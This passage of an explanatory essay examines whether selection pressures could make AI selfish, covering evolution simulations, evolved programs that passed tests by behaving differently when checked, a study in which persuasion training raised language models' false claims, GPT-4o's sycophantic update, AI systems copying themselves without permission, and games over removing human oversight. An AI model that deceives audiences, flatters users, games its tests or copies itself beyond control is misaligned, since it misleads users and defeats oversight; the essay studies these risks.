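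High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. If being capable and deceiving human judges both help an AI gain computing power, and the two advantages add up, selection favours both traits. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, because human judges can be fooled. That would help where the task captures what people want, but traits it doesn't measure could still change, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding tests. And if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, people would be at risk even if nearly all the others were close to maximum fitness.

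Harris's model has no human population, so it can't show whether people and AIs would coexist. Its programs don't communicate or adjust their designs in response to human behaviour, and people never lose control of the computers. Lo and Zhao's gloomier results mostly concern what happens after people lose that control, or stop using it well. In both papers, the accuracy of human judgment matters at least as much as how strongly people act on it.

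### A model that assumes improvement

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) starts from ecological mutualism, in which two species benefit each other, as bees and flowers do. People supply AI systems with data, energy and maintenance, and get services in return. A single score combines safety, mutual benefit, the ability to reverse mistakes and the freedom of AI to develop, with a deduction for conflict. In the model, society moves in whichever direction raises the score fastest.

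From this, Chakraborty proves that society always reaches the same stable state, wherever it begins, if governance and other restraining forces are strong enough compared with the pull of mutual benefit. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends largely on the assumption that society moves towards a better score. Companies competing for customers, or AI lineages competing for chips, may lower the score while each does what is best for itself. The model also doesn't include selection among AI lineages, so nothing in it would make a helpful AI lose out to a selfish one.

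The simulations are less reassuring than the proof. Chakraborty ran a simplified version of the model from 1,225 starting points, which differed in how developed AI was and how strong governance was. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. Highly developed AI at the start usually led to domination. The simulated society evidently doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, since every starting point would then have led to the same outcome. The percentages also depend on which starting points were chosen, so, like Lo and Zhao's, they are not a forecast.

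In Chakraborty's simulation, an index of coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320 with no governance and to 0.352 with too much. Lo and Zhao also found that penalties can be too strong, but in their model heavy penalties backfire because AIs that cheat outgrow honest ones. Chakraborty found no domination by AI under heavy governance. The index fell largely because it counts the development of AI as part of coexistence, so any rule that holds AI back lowers it. Someone who cared only about human welfare could judge strict rules differently based on the same simulation.

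## What have experiments and real deployments shown?

The simulation results of Lo and Zhao and Chakraborty depended heavily on the rules and starting conditions they chose. Researchers have been running experiments on evolving programs for more than 30 years, and the programs have often evolved in ways nobody expected.

### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra to study evolution without choosing the winners himself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray describes starting each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The copies took turns running and copying themselves. Once the memory was about 80% full, Tierra started deleting programs, usually the oldest or those that made the most errors. Ray made the copying slightly unreliable, so that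 one bit (a single 0 or 1) changed for roughly every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

Programs in Tierra that left more copies became more common, without anyone scoring them. This made Tierra a small version of the ecosystem scenario, except that Ray could end it at any time.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which Ray's laptop could execute in under an hour. One kind began with a single changed bit. Each program located its beginning and end by searching for short marker patterns, and the mutation turned a marker in the middle into a second end marker. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copied only those 45. Its offspring lacked the instructions for copying, but Tierra allowed programs to run their neighbours' code, so they used a neighbour's. They had less to copy than their hosts and could multiply faster.

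Some hosts then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs evolved ways to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying code of one of these programs, the program captured the parasite's processor time and from then on used it to copy itself. These programs drove the parasites to extinction. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

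Tierra supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce selfishness without a motive, at least where nobody directs the selection. It gives less support to the idea that competition selects for intelligence, because the parasites succeeded by losing instructions. The smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

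Ray could also change the direction of evolution by changing one rule, which set how much processor time each program got per turn. If every program got the same amount, short programs had the advantage. If processor time rose faster than program length, long programs had the advantage, and programs usually grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. Someone who knew the rule could have predicted whether programs would tend to shrink or grow, but the parasites would have been much harder to predict.

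The parasites didn't wipe out their original hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from any copying instructions to reproduce, and they died off until the hosts recovered. In one test without mutation, Ray started with 20 sizes of host, and eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the test with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Dependence restrained these parasites, as Butler hoped it would restrain the machines, but a program that could copy itself unaided wouldn't have that limit.

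### Programs that met the wrong target

Most researchers who evolve programs act as breeders. They score each program with a formula, called a fitness function, and breed from the highest scorers. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories about how evolved programs had surprised them, and chose 32 of the 90 they received. In many of these stories, the programs scored well without doing what the researcher wanted.

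In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another experiment, a system for repairing faulty software had to fix a program that sorted lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed. A third experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and its competitors perfect scores.

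The case most relevant to AI safety tests comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to keep his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

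Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage during the run and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

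These programs had no awareness of being tested. Repeated testing had selected for passing the test, as Hendrycks feared would happen with AI. Ofria's solution suggests that continuing to check systems while they are in use could help.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen. The researchers in the stories usually noticed the problem and fixed it, but the collection couldn't include failures that nobody noticed.

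### Language models competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of American congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 examples and tested them on 1,024 others.

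The audience was 20 fictional people, each with a biography, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each read two messages, commented on both and chose one. In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like the one that most of the audience preferred. In the other, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems such as false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model only as good as the original would win 50% of comparisons.

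| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Problem checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
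| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in the social media posts. Although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

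The abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. "Sales" here also means choices between two pitches, not actual purchases. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Some of the increases are also small. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by about three pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and twice flagged the same share before and after training, so the rise may be noise. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024 posts, with similar results in all three checks.

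El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% of their original rates. This time Llama's misrepresentation rate rose clearly, from 2.44% to 3.58%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the harm depends partly on the audience.

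El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches to see whether the gains would carry over to human readers. The readers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. But they spent no money and couldn't find out later that a product was not as described. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might punish false claims, which could reduce the harm.

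### Selection or ordinary training?

Whether this experiment involved selection depends on what counts as an individual. If each message is an individual, rejection fine-tuning meets Lewontin's conditions fairly well. Messages vary, the audience prefers some of them, and training makes later messages resemble the preferred ones. This is artificial selection, because the audience chooses, as the user did in Dawkins's program. Text feedback is less like selection, because the model also learns from comments about what readers liked.

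If each model counts as an individual, there was no selection. El and Zou modified each model directly, and no model went out of use because a rival outsold it. In Price's equation, the change would belong to the transmission term.

Hendrycks expects companies with honest AI to lose business until they change their ways or close. El and Zou show that training for persuasion can make AI models' sales pitches more appealing but also less honest. They didn't test whether an honest company would fail, or try rewarding the models for accuracy as well as popularity. They suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, but warn that no set of checks would catch everything.

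Developers can block some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the election task. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model that millions of people were using. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year (Willison, 2025). The one released on 25 April 2025 made the model markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

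User approval contributed to the problem in two ways. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers thought the new model seemed slightly off, but good results in the A/B tests persuaded the company to release it.

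The thumbs-up reward was ordinary training, much like El and Zou's. The A/B tests were closer to artificial selection between models, because they helped decide which version would run in ChatGPT. Both relied on what users liked at the time. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

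Suppose 70% of users approve of an answer that praises their bad business plan, and 50% approve of one that points out its flaws. Training on approval alone will favour praise, even if most of those users later lose money. Such approval would be a targeting error in Lo and Zhao's model.

The withdrawal supports Boudry's view that developers can reverse a harmful change before it builds up over generations. But this change was easy to notice, and users complained almost immediately. If the model had become only slightly more flattering with each update, developers might have kept the trait much longer because of the model's good test results.

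When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmer manner. The company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. These users had various reasons for preferring GPT-4o, and they weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Still, their attachment kept the model in use for about six more months, as one would expect from Hendrycks's argument about systems that are hard to shut down, and this didn't require the model to want to stay in use or do anything to bring it about.

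OpenAI had the final say because only it had GPT-4o's weights. If the weights had been public, the model's admirers could have kept running and modifying it for as long as they liked.

### Software that copies itself

Computer viruses and worms spread without the permission of the computers' owners. A virus attaches itself to other programs or files, while a worm spreads across networks on its own. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Boudry calls them a "decades-long natural experiment". He says they have mutated constantly since the 1980s and have never come close to taking over the internet.

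Ray, however, wrote in 1991 that viruses and worms could copy themselves but could not evolve. Almost any random change to an ordinary program stops it from working, so he gave Tierra a special language of only 32 instructions that could tolerate mutations better. The two claims are compatible if "mutating" means something different in each. Some viruses encode each copy differently, which hides them from antivirus software but doesn't change what they do. When a virus gains a new ability, a person has usually written it.

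The history of worms is therefore good evidence about how well defenders cope with software that copies itself, but poor evidence about how they would cope with software that evolves. AI may also remove the obstacle that Ray described, because a small change to a model's weights usually doesn't break it, and a language model can rewrite a program without breaking it. But a worm can be tiny, while a capable AI model needs a lot of computing power. One of Boudry's readers doubted that an escaped AI could steal enough computing power to improve itself without anyone noticing.

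In the self-copying tests that Müller and colleagues cite as a warning, some AI systems copied themselves to other computers without permission. But Müller and colleagues say these abilities are "not yet a consequence of evolution". The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is even weaker evidence of evolution. It was dangerous, unsanctioned behaviour by trained agents, and it shows that AI systems can cause serious trouble without having evolved to be selfish.

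### What nobody has observed

No study has yet observed capable AI systems evolving in an open-ended way outside human control. This would require a population of AIs to keep copying themselves with heritable differences and to keep developing new abilities over many generations, without anyone choosing which AIs were copied.

Evolution in a computer has not convincingly kept producing novelty, even among simple programs, and researchers still don't know how to make it do so indefinitely. Tierra produced a burst of new forms, but Russell Standish later measured the complexity of its programs and found no growth. In 1997, Mark Bedau and colleagues compared a similar system with the fossil record and concluded that such systems lacked the continuing innovation of life on Earth.

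The lack of observations is only mildly reassuring, because AI systems that can copy themselves are very new and the most direct experiment would mean releasing some that nobody could reliably recall. Ray kept his programs inside a simulated computer partly because he thought evolving programs on real machines might be hard to eradicate. Evolving AI could also do harm long before its evolution became open-ended, just as one of Ray's parasites needed only a single changed bit to emerge.

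## Could humans and machines become one evolving unit?

Hendrycks expects machines to push people aside, and Boudry expects people to go on breeding machines. Both assume that people and machines will keep reproducing separately. Some biologists have instead considered a merger of the two, with natural selection acting on the combination. A merged human and AI would reproduce only as a unit. Chakraborty's model of mutual benefit doesn't go that far, since bees and flowers help each other but still produce their own offspring. A merger would also differ from the transition that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about, in which evolving AI dominates or replaces people.

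### How separate organisms become one

In a major transition, units that reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. One such event produced the eukaryotic cell, the kind of cell that makes up animals and plants. A bacterium began living with another microbe, an archaeon, and ended up inside it. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, and the archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus. Mitochondria still have a few genes and still divide, but they reach the next generation only if the cell does, so a mitochondrion that ruins its cell also loses its own chance of being passed on. Biologists call this a shared reproductive fate.

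Multicellular life began when the daughters of a single cell stayed together. Biologists call a union of relatives like this "fraternal" and a union of unrelated partners "egalitarian", though the unrelated partners needn't have equal power. A merger of humans and AI would be egalitarian. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, a transition to a new kind of individual is complete once the original units can replicate only as part of the larger whole.

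The parts can still come into conflict. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) reviews how organisms limit this conflict. A body that grows from one cell starts with genetically identical cells, so no cell line gains by competing with the others. But mutations accumulate as the body grows, and some mutant cells multiply without restraint and cause cancer. In many ant, bee and wasp colonies, workers stop one another from reproducing.

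Mitochondria could also compete with one another. If a child inherited them from both parents, the type that multiplied faster could take over the child's cells even if it supplied less energy. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent largely prevents this.

### Rainey's inheritance rule

Paul Rainey, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, thinks people and AI could start to merge with surprisingly little effort. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that selection can't act on groups until they reproduce and their offspring resemble them, so it can't explain how either trait first arose. He proposes that a group's surroundings can produce both traits at first, which he calls "ecological scaffolding".

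He imagines a pond where microbes form mats around reeds, which hold the mats near the oxygen at the surface. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks. Cells from another mat then settle on the bare reed and grow into a mat like the one they left. So the mats vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, but only because the reeds are spaced apart. Cells that divide slowly but make a strong glue can outcompete faster-dividing cells in the long run, because their mat lasts long enough to start others.

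Two of Rainey's colleagues tested the idea with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and started two new ones from each, using about 100 cells per sample. The green strain grew faster and had taken over completely after 35 rounds when the researchers chose communities at random, but yellow communities persisted when they chose by colour.

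Selection among groups had overcome selection among cells, but the experiment didn't show the strains becoming dependent on each other. Rainey relies on a mathematical model for that. In it, the strains evolve ways of keeping their mixture stable, and the mixture remains heritable after the outside selection stops.

With people and AI, a law could play the part of the reeds. Everyone would have to own an AI device, and parents would have to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Pairs of people and AIs would then meet Lewontin's conditions:

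- Variation: each AI would have learned from a different person.
- Heredity: children would receive copies of their parents' AI as well as their genes.
- Differences in reproduction: some pairs would have more children, perhaps because the AI gave better advice about health or finding a partner.

Rainey expects people and their AIs to become more dependent on each other under this selection, until the law is no longer necessary. He would probably have children inherit an AI from only one parent, because mitochondria are usually inherited that way. If a child received both parents' AIs, the one that held the child's attention better might displace the one that gave better advice.

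Rainey calls a transition to one evolving unit "imminently realizable", since it requires only copying files, not putting AI into human genes. Phones already influence whom people meet and how they look after their health, and parents already hand down old phones with their apps and subscriptions. Unlike a hammer, which also affects its user's life, an AI can learn from its user and respond immediately. Rainey thinks human societies are far less likely to become single organisms like beehives, because individuals would gain too much by breaking the rules.

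His argument shows that a simple rule would be enough to start the process, but not that any country would adopt it. He also fears that governments or religious groups would tamper with what children inherited. A second-hand phone is also very different from what he describes, because a child can delete everything on it in a minute.

### One AI for everybody

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a different arrangement in a 2025 opinion piece in PNAS. They imagine an AI that spreads throughout society and doesn't reproduce, rather than one AI per person. It learns from people, advises them and rewrites its own code in response. People would reproduce and supply energy, while the AI would coordinate information. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opinion piece's opening paragraphs.

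The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what the two biologists regard as early signs of a merger: AI already affects people's careers and choice of partners, people and AI systems shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember things and make decisions. Hochberg says in it that a merger need not be threatening, because in many of life's transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more stable forms of organisation resulted. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that both biologists find it hard to predict whether this transition would be adaptive, and that they want people to keep their agency.

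All of these signs could appear without a new evolving unit. A single worldwide system has no rivals and no offspring, so selection can't act on it. Bownds suggests that cultures combined with different AIs could compete, but competition may not be enough. Rainey argued in a 2023 paper that human societies don't leave offspring societies as beehives do. He compared one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, which didn't create a new kind of individual.

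### Three routes

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, makes the same distinction between influencing evolution and becoming a new individual. He calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage produces the new component itself, as people have produced AI, instead of taking it in from outside. Some cancers have become separate lineages in this way, starting as the cells of a dog or a Tasmanian devil and now spreading from animal to animal as parasites. In experiments with microbes, by contrast, mutant cells that exploited their group became the cells from which new groups grew.

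Rainey describes three routes by which AI might change human evolution.

| Route | How the AI continues | Could a new individual form? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Developers retrain and update it, but it has no offspring | No, although it changes selection on people |
| Self-reproducing AI | AI lineages evolve separately and become tied to people | Yes, much as the eukaryotic cell did |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass their AI on to their children | Yes, and Rainey considers this the clearest case |

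Rainey and Hochberg's society-wide system belongs in the first row. Suppose most couples met through one matchmaking AI, and it worked better for talkative people. Genes that make people talkative could become more common, but no person and AI would have reproduced as a unit. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only together with a particular AI system.

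Self-reproducing AIs could evolve interests that conflict with those of their human partners. Rainey expects such partnerships to need policing, penalties or a way to choose better partners, as biological ones do.

Inherited AI is a more general form of the 2023 proposal. Rainey called the device example "naive" in his preprint of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, but he kept the principle that children must reliably receive their parents' AI. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that his paper only sets out how to recognise a merger and doesn't predict one.

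### Which partner would be in control?

Merger may be safer for people than displacement, because an AI that could reproduce only with people would die out with them, but survival wouldn't guarantee them much freedom. The ancestors of mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. Selection would favour whatever arrangement helped the combination reproduce, regardless of which partner had created the other.

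Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that if a person and an AI became one evolutionary individual, that alone would not give them a single mind. Mitochondria, for example, are passed on only when a person reproduces, but they don't share that person's thoughts.

### Months and decades

Human generations last decades, while developers may replace an AI model within months. The AI that a mother used as a teenager will probably be obsolete before her child can talk. Rainey (2023) addresses this mismatch in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*. He writes that devices and operating systems can change quickly as long as children receive the state of the algorithms that have learned to respond to their parents.

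The AI's learned state would have to survive many upgrades. Suppose a family replaces its AI once a year and each replacement keeps 90% of what the old one had learned. After 30 years, only about 4% of the original learning would remain. If each replacement kept 99%, about 74% would remain. Saved notes might survive intact, but a new model could interpret them differently.

A difference in speed doesn't rule out a merger. The bacteria in the red and green experiment divided many times between rounds, and selection among communities still prevailed. But the researchers eliminated half the communities every two days, which is far harsher selection than any difference in how many children people have. Their 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take about 1,000 years, during which developers would redesign AI many times.

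Rainey expects AI's ability to learn to speed up the process. That ability could make people dependent on AI quickly, but they could become dependent through habit and convenience, without any difference in how many children they had.

### Copies between strangers

A child can get an AI from someone other than a parent. A company can send the same model to a billion unrelated people, and any of them can switch to a different model.

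*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compared 106 partnerships between bacteria and animal, plant or fungal hosts, using experiments in which researchers had removed the bacteria. Hosts that normally got the bacteria from their parents lost an average of 52% of their fitness, compared with 21% for hosts that got them from elsewhere. This is a correlation, but it fits the theory that inheriting a partner encourages dependence.

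The giant tubeworm can't live without the bacteria that feed it, yet each generation picks them up from the sea rather than inheriting them. People could become equally dependent on AI and still get it from a company, so even complete dependence wouldn't show that humans and machines had become one evolving unit.

Switching can also outweigh the effects of inheritance. Suppose half of mothers use assistant A and have an average of 2.2 children, while the other half use assistant B and have 2.0. If every child inherits and keeps a copy of its mother's assistant, A's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in a generation. An advertising campaign that persuaded one in 20 of B's users to switch would raise it from 50% to 52.5% in a few weeks.

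Rainey recognises this problem for the microbes in our bodies. He writes that people and their microbes would evolve as units if mothers passed the microbes on at birth and no others arrived later. His rule for AI seems to need a similar limit on switching, but he doesn't propose one.

Being free to switch AIs might be good for people, though. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) found in mathematical models that microbes moving between unrelated hosts can evolve to be more helpful when hosts choose their partners. Customers who can leave a bad AI have similar influence, which they would lose if they had to keep their parents' AI for life.

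### Companies in place of parents

Parents can't leave their children an AI they don't control. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users who had grown attached to the model couldn't keep it. A government could force companies to transfer what an AI had learned, but companies would still decide how the next model used it.

In a 2026 paper, Rainey suggests that companies might become the evolving units. Businesses vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring that closely resemble them. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in portable AI, it could copy them to a new site and hire new people there. Competition would then favour the firms that copied themselves most successfully. Schönfeldt develops this idea in a short preliminary analysis, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*,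 arguing that firms rarely replicate today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure take so many resources.

This version avoids some of the earlier objections. A firm could open a new branch within months rather than wait a human generation, and its control over the copies would help it reproduce.

But the employees wouldn't reproduce with the firm. Their children wouldn't automatically work there, and their families would survive if the firm closed. People would therefore not have completed the transition, because they could still have descendants outside the larger unit. The evolving lineage would consist of the firm's software and routines, with people hired as needed. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep employees who comply with the AI's decisions. People could lose much of their independence this way without merging with a machine.

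## Does evolution ignore what individuals want?

The self-copying firms that Rainey imagines would spread if obedient employees made them more competitive, whether or not the employees liked taking orders from an AI. It is tempting to conclude that evolution ignores what individuals want, but that could mean several things:

- Selection has no aims.
- Preferences have no effect on the outcome.
- Preferences affect the outcome, but those of powerful people count for more.
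- Competition can defeat a preference that everybody shares.

Selection has no aims, but individuals' preferences still affect what happens. Power often decides whose preferences count. Competition can defeat even a shared preference, though whether it does depends on the case, and most of the serious disagreement about AI concerns this possibility.

### Selection has no aims, but people do

In *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, Masley (2026) describes natural selection as a blind process that built human minds in small steps, with no goal. The biologist PZ Myers, in Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (2026), accuses AI advocates of crudely mangling the concepts of evolutionary biology. One such mistake is to treat evolution as having a plan that overrides ours, since a process without aims can't oppose anyone's wishes.

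Evolution can involve creatures that have wishes, however, and those wishes can affect the outcome. Darwin thought peacocks evolved showy tails because peahens chose the showier males. If peahens had preferred plain tails, peacocks would look different today. The preferences of breeders, buyers and voters also affect outcomes. Italians voted against nuclear power in three referendums in 1987, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactor. Users' approval helped OpenAI decide which version of GPT-4o to release.

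Preferences can shape evolution even if they are themselves products of it. The taste of peahens evolved, for example, and it still shaped the peacock's tail. Masley holds that unguided evolution explains everything about us, including our minds, but that would not mean our preferences have no effect on how we evolve.

### Unequal influence

How much a preference counts depends on how a society combines preferences. Suppose 900 people would each pay $10 for a cautious AI assistant, and 100 people would each pay $200 for one that breaks rules on their behalf. In a vote, the cautious assistant would win nine to one. In a market, the rule-breaking assistant would bring in $20,000 to the cautious one's $9,000, so companies would put more effort into it.

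People with no money to spend have no influence in this market, even if the rule-breaking assistant harms them. They may have influence through elections, if the government can regulate the product. So a forecast based on what people want also has to predict which decisions will be left to markets, voters, company boards or armies.

### The oversight game

Competition can also defeat a preference that all the competitors share. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep human oversight, in which people check an AI's important decisions before it acts on them. Oversight makes accidents less likely, but it is slow and expensive. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

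| | B keeps oversight | B removes oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A removes oversight | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps oversight, A gets 4 by removing it and 3 by keeping it. If B removes oversight, A gets 2 by removing it too and 1 by keeping it. A does better by removing it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both remove it and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

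Each developer in this game still acts on what it wants, but neither can choose the other's move. A developer that cared enough about oversight for its own sake would keep it even if its rival dropped it. It would then get 1 while its rival got 4, and if the game stood for years of competition, the developer that kept oversight might go out of business.

A penalty of 1.5 for removing oversight reverses the result. A developer that removed oversight alone would get 2.5, less than the 3 from keeping it. If the other developer removed oversight, removing it too would bring 0.5, less than the 1 from keeping it. Governments could impose such a penalty by law or treaty. Any penalty above 1 is enough if enforcers catch every offender, but a penalty of 1.5 works only if they catch more than two-thirds.

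Restraint may also survive without a penalty if the developers interact repeatedly. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, argues that the leading countries and companies are few enough to cooperate in this way. Suppose each developer keeps oversight until the other removes it, and then removes its own for good. The first to remove oversight gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round. A developer therefore does at least as well by keeping oversight if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another.

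But if the only developer to remove oversight got 10 instead of 4, it would gain 7 immediately, and restraint would be worthwhile only if the chance of another round were at least seven in eight. If removing oversight let one developer dominate the industry permanently, there might be no later rounds in which to punish it.

These payoffs are invented, and different ones would produce a different game. If accidents were severe enough that a developer removing oversight on its own got only 2.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, each developer would keep oversight as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Mistrust would then be the problem, and inspections might solve it without any penalty.

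### When enjoyment stops paying

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) applied similar reasoning to humanity's future. He argued that we can't assume evolution will keep producing more of what we value just because it produced us. Many things people value, such as music, humour, play and love, may have spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Dancing or telling stories well, for example, showed potential mates and allies that a person was healthy and clever. If people or machines found easier ways to prove their abilities, these displays could become a waste of time.

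Bostrom imagined a future in which the beings that spread fastest do nothing but work. In another of his scenarios, people have copied their minds into computers, and it becomes more efficient to replace parts of those minds with standard components hired from outside. Minds that do this outcompete minds that don't, until an advanced economy runs with nobody conscious in it, even if nobody wanted that result.

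Suppose two groups begin with equal resources and can each increase them by 20% a year. One reinvests all its gains, while the other spends a tenth of them on music and leisure and so grows by 18%. The second group's share of the total falls from 50% to 30% after 50 years, and to about 3% after 200.

Whether this is a disaster depends on whether total resources can grow. If they can, the music lovers are nearly 4,000 times richer after 50 years than when they started. If the total is fixed and only the shares change, they have lost more than nine-tenths of their resources after 200 years. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if growth rates differ and either resources are scarce or rivals are strong enough to take what they want.

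He did not claim that this danger was inevitable. He thought a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, could prevent it by changing which ways of life were advantageous. Owners who are already rich could also choose to enjoy themselves instead of competing, if others respected their property.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might lose that protection without any AI seizing power. It argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed their cooperation. Governments needed people's taxes, military service and consent, and companies needed workers. Strikes and protests worked partly because ordinary people could withhold something powerful people wanted.

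If AI can do the work more cheaply than people, institutions can prosper without most people's cooperation. A government might get nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies and use AI to police its citizens. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that citizens would then become a liability to their country. They could still campaign for a larger share of what AI produced, but governments that restricted citizens' freedom to campaign might gain an advantage over those that didn't.

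Culture could change for a similar reason. A belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children used to weaken any society that adopted it. Once machines do the work, such a belief would harm society much less, so it could spread further. AI systems might also produce most of the news, films and advice that shape what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. People who lose their wages have less influence over politicians, who then have less reason to protect them. AI-generated media could persuade voters that handing decisions to machines is progress. Kulveit and colleagues warn that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

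### Who would keep power?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still own the machines. Unless AIs can own property, the machines' income would go to those owners. Governments could tax it, and owners could use AI to invest on their behalf.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to owners of capital. Everyone earns the same wage, but the richest tenth of the population owns 90% of the capital. The other nine-tenths receive 58 units: 54 in wages and 4 from capital. AI then takes over all the work and doubles production to 200. Wages disappear, and the poorer nine-tenths receive only 20 units. A tax of about 21% on the income of the richest tenth would be enough to restore their income to 58 units.

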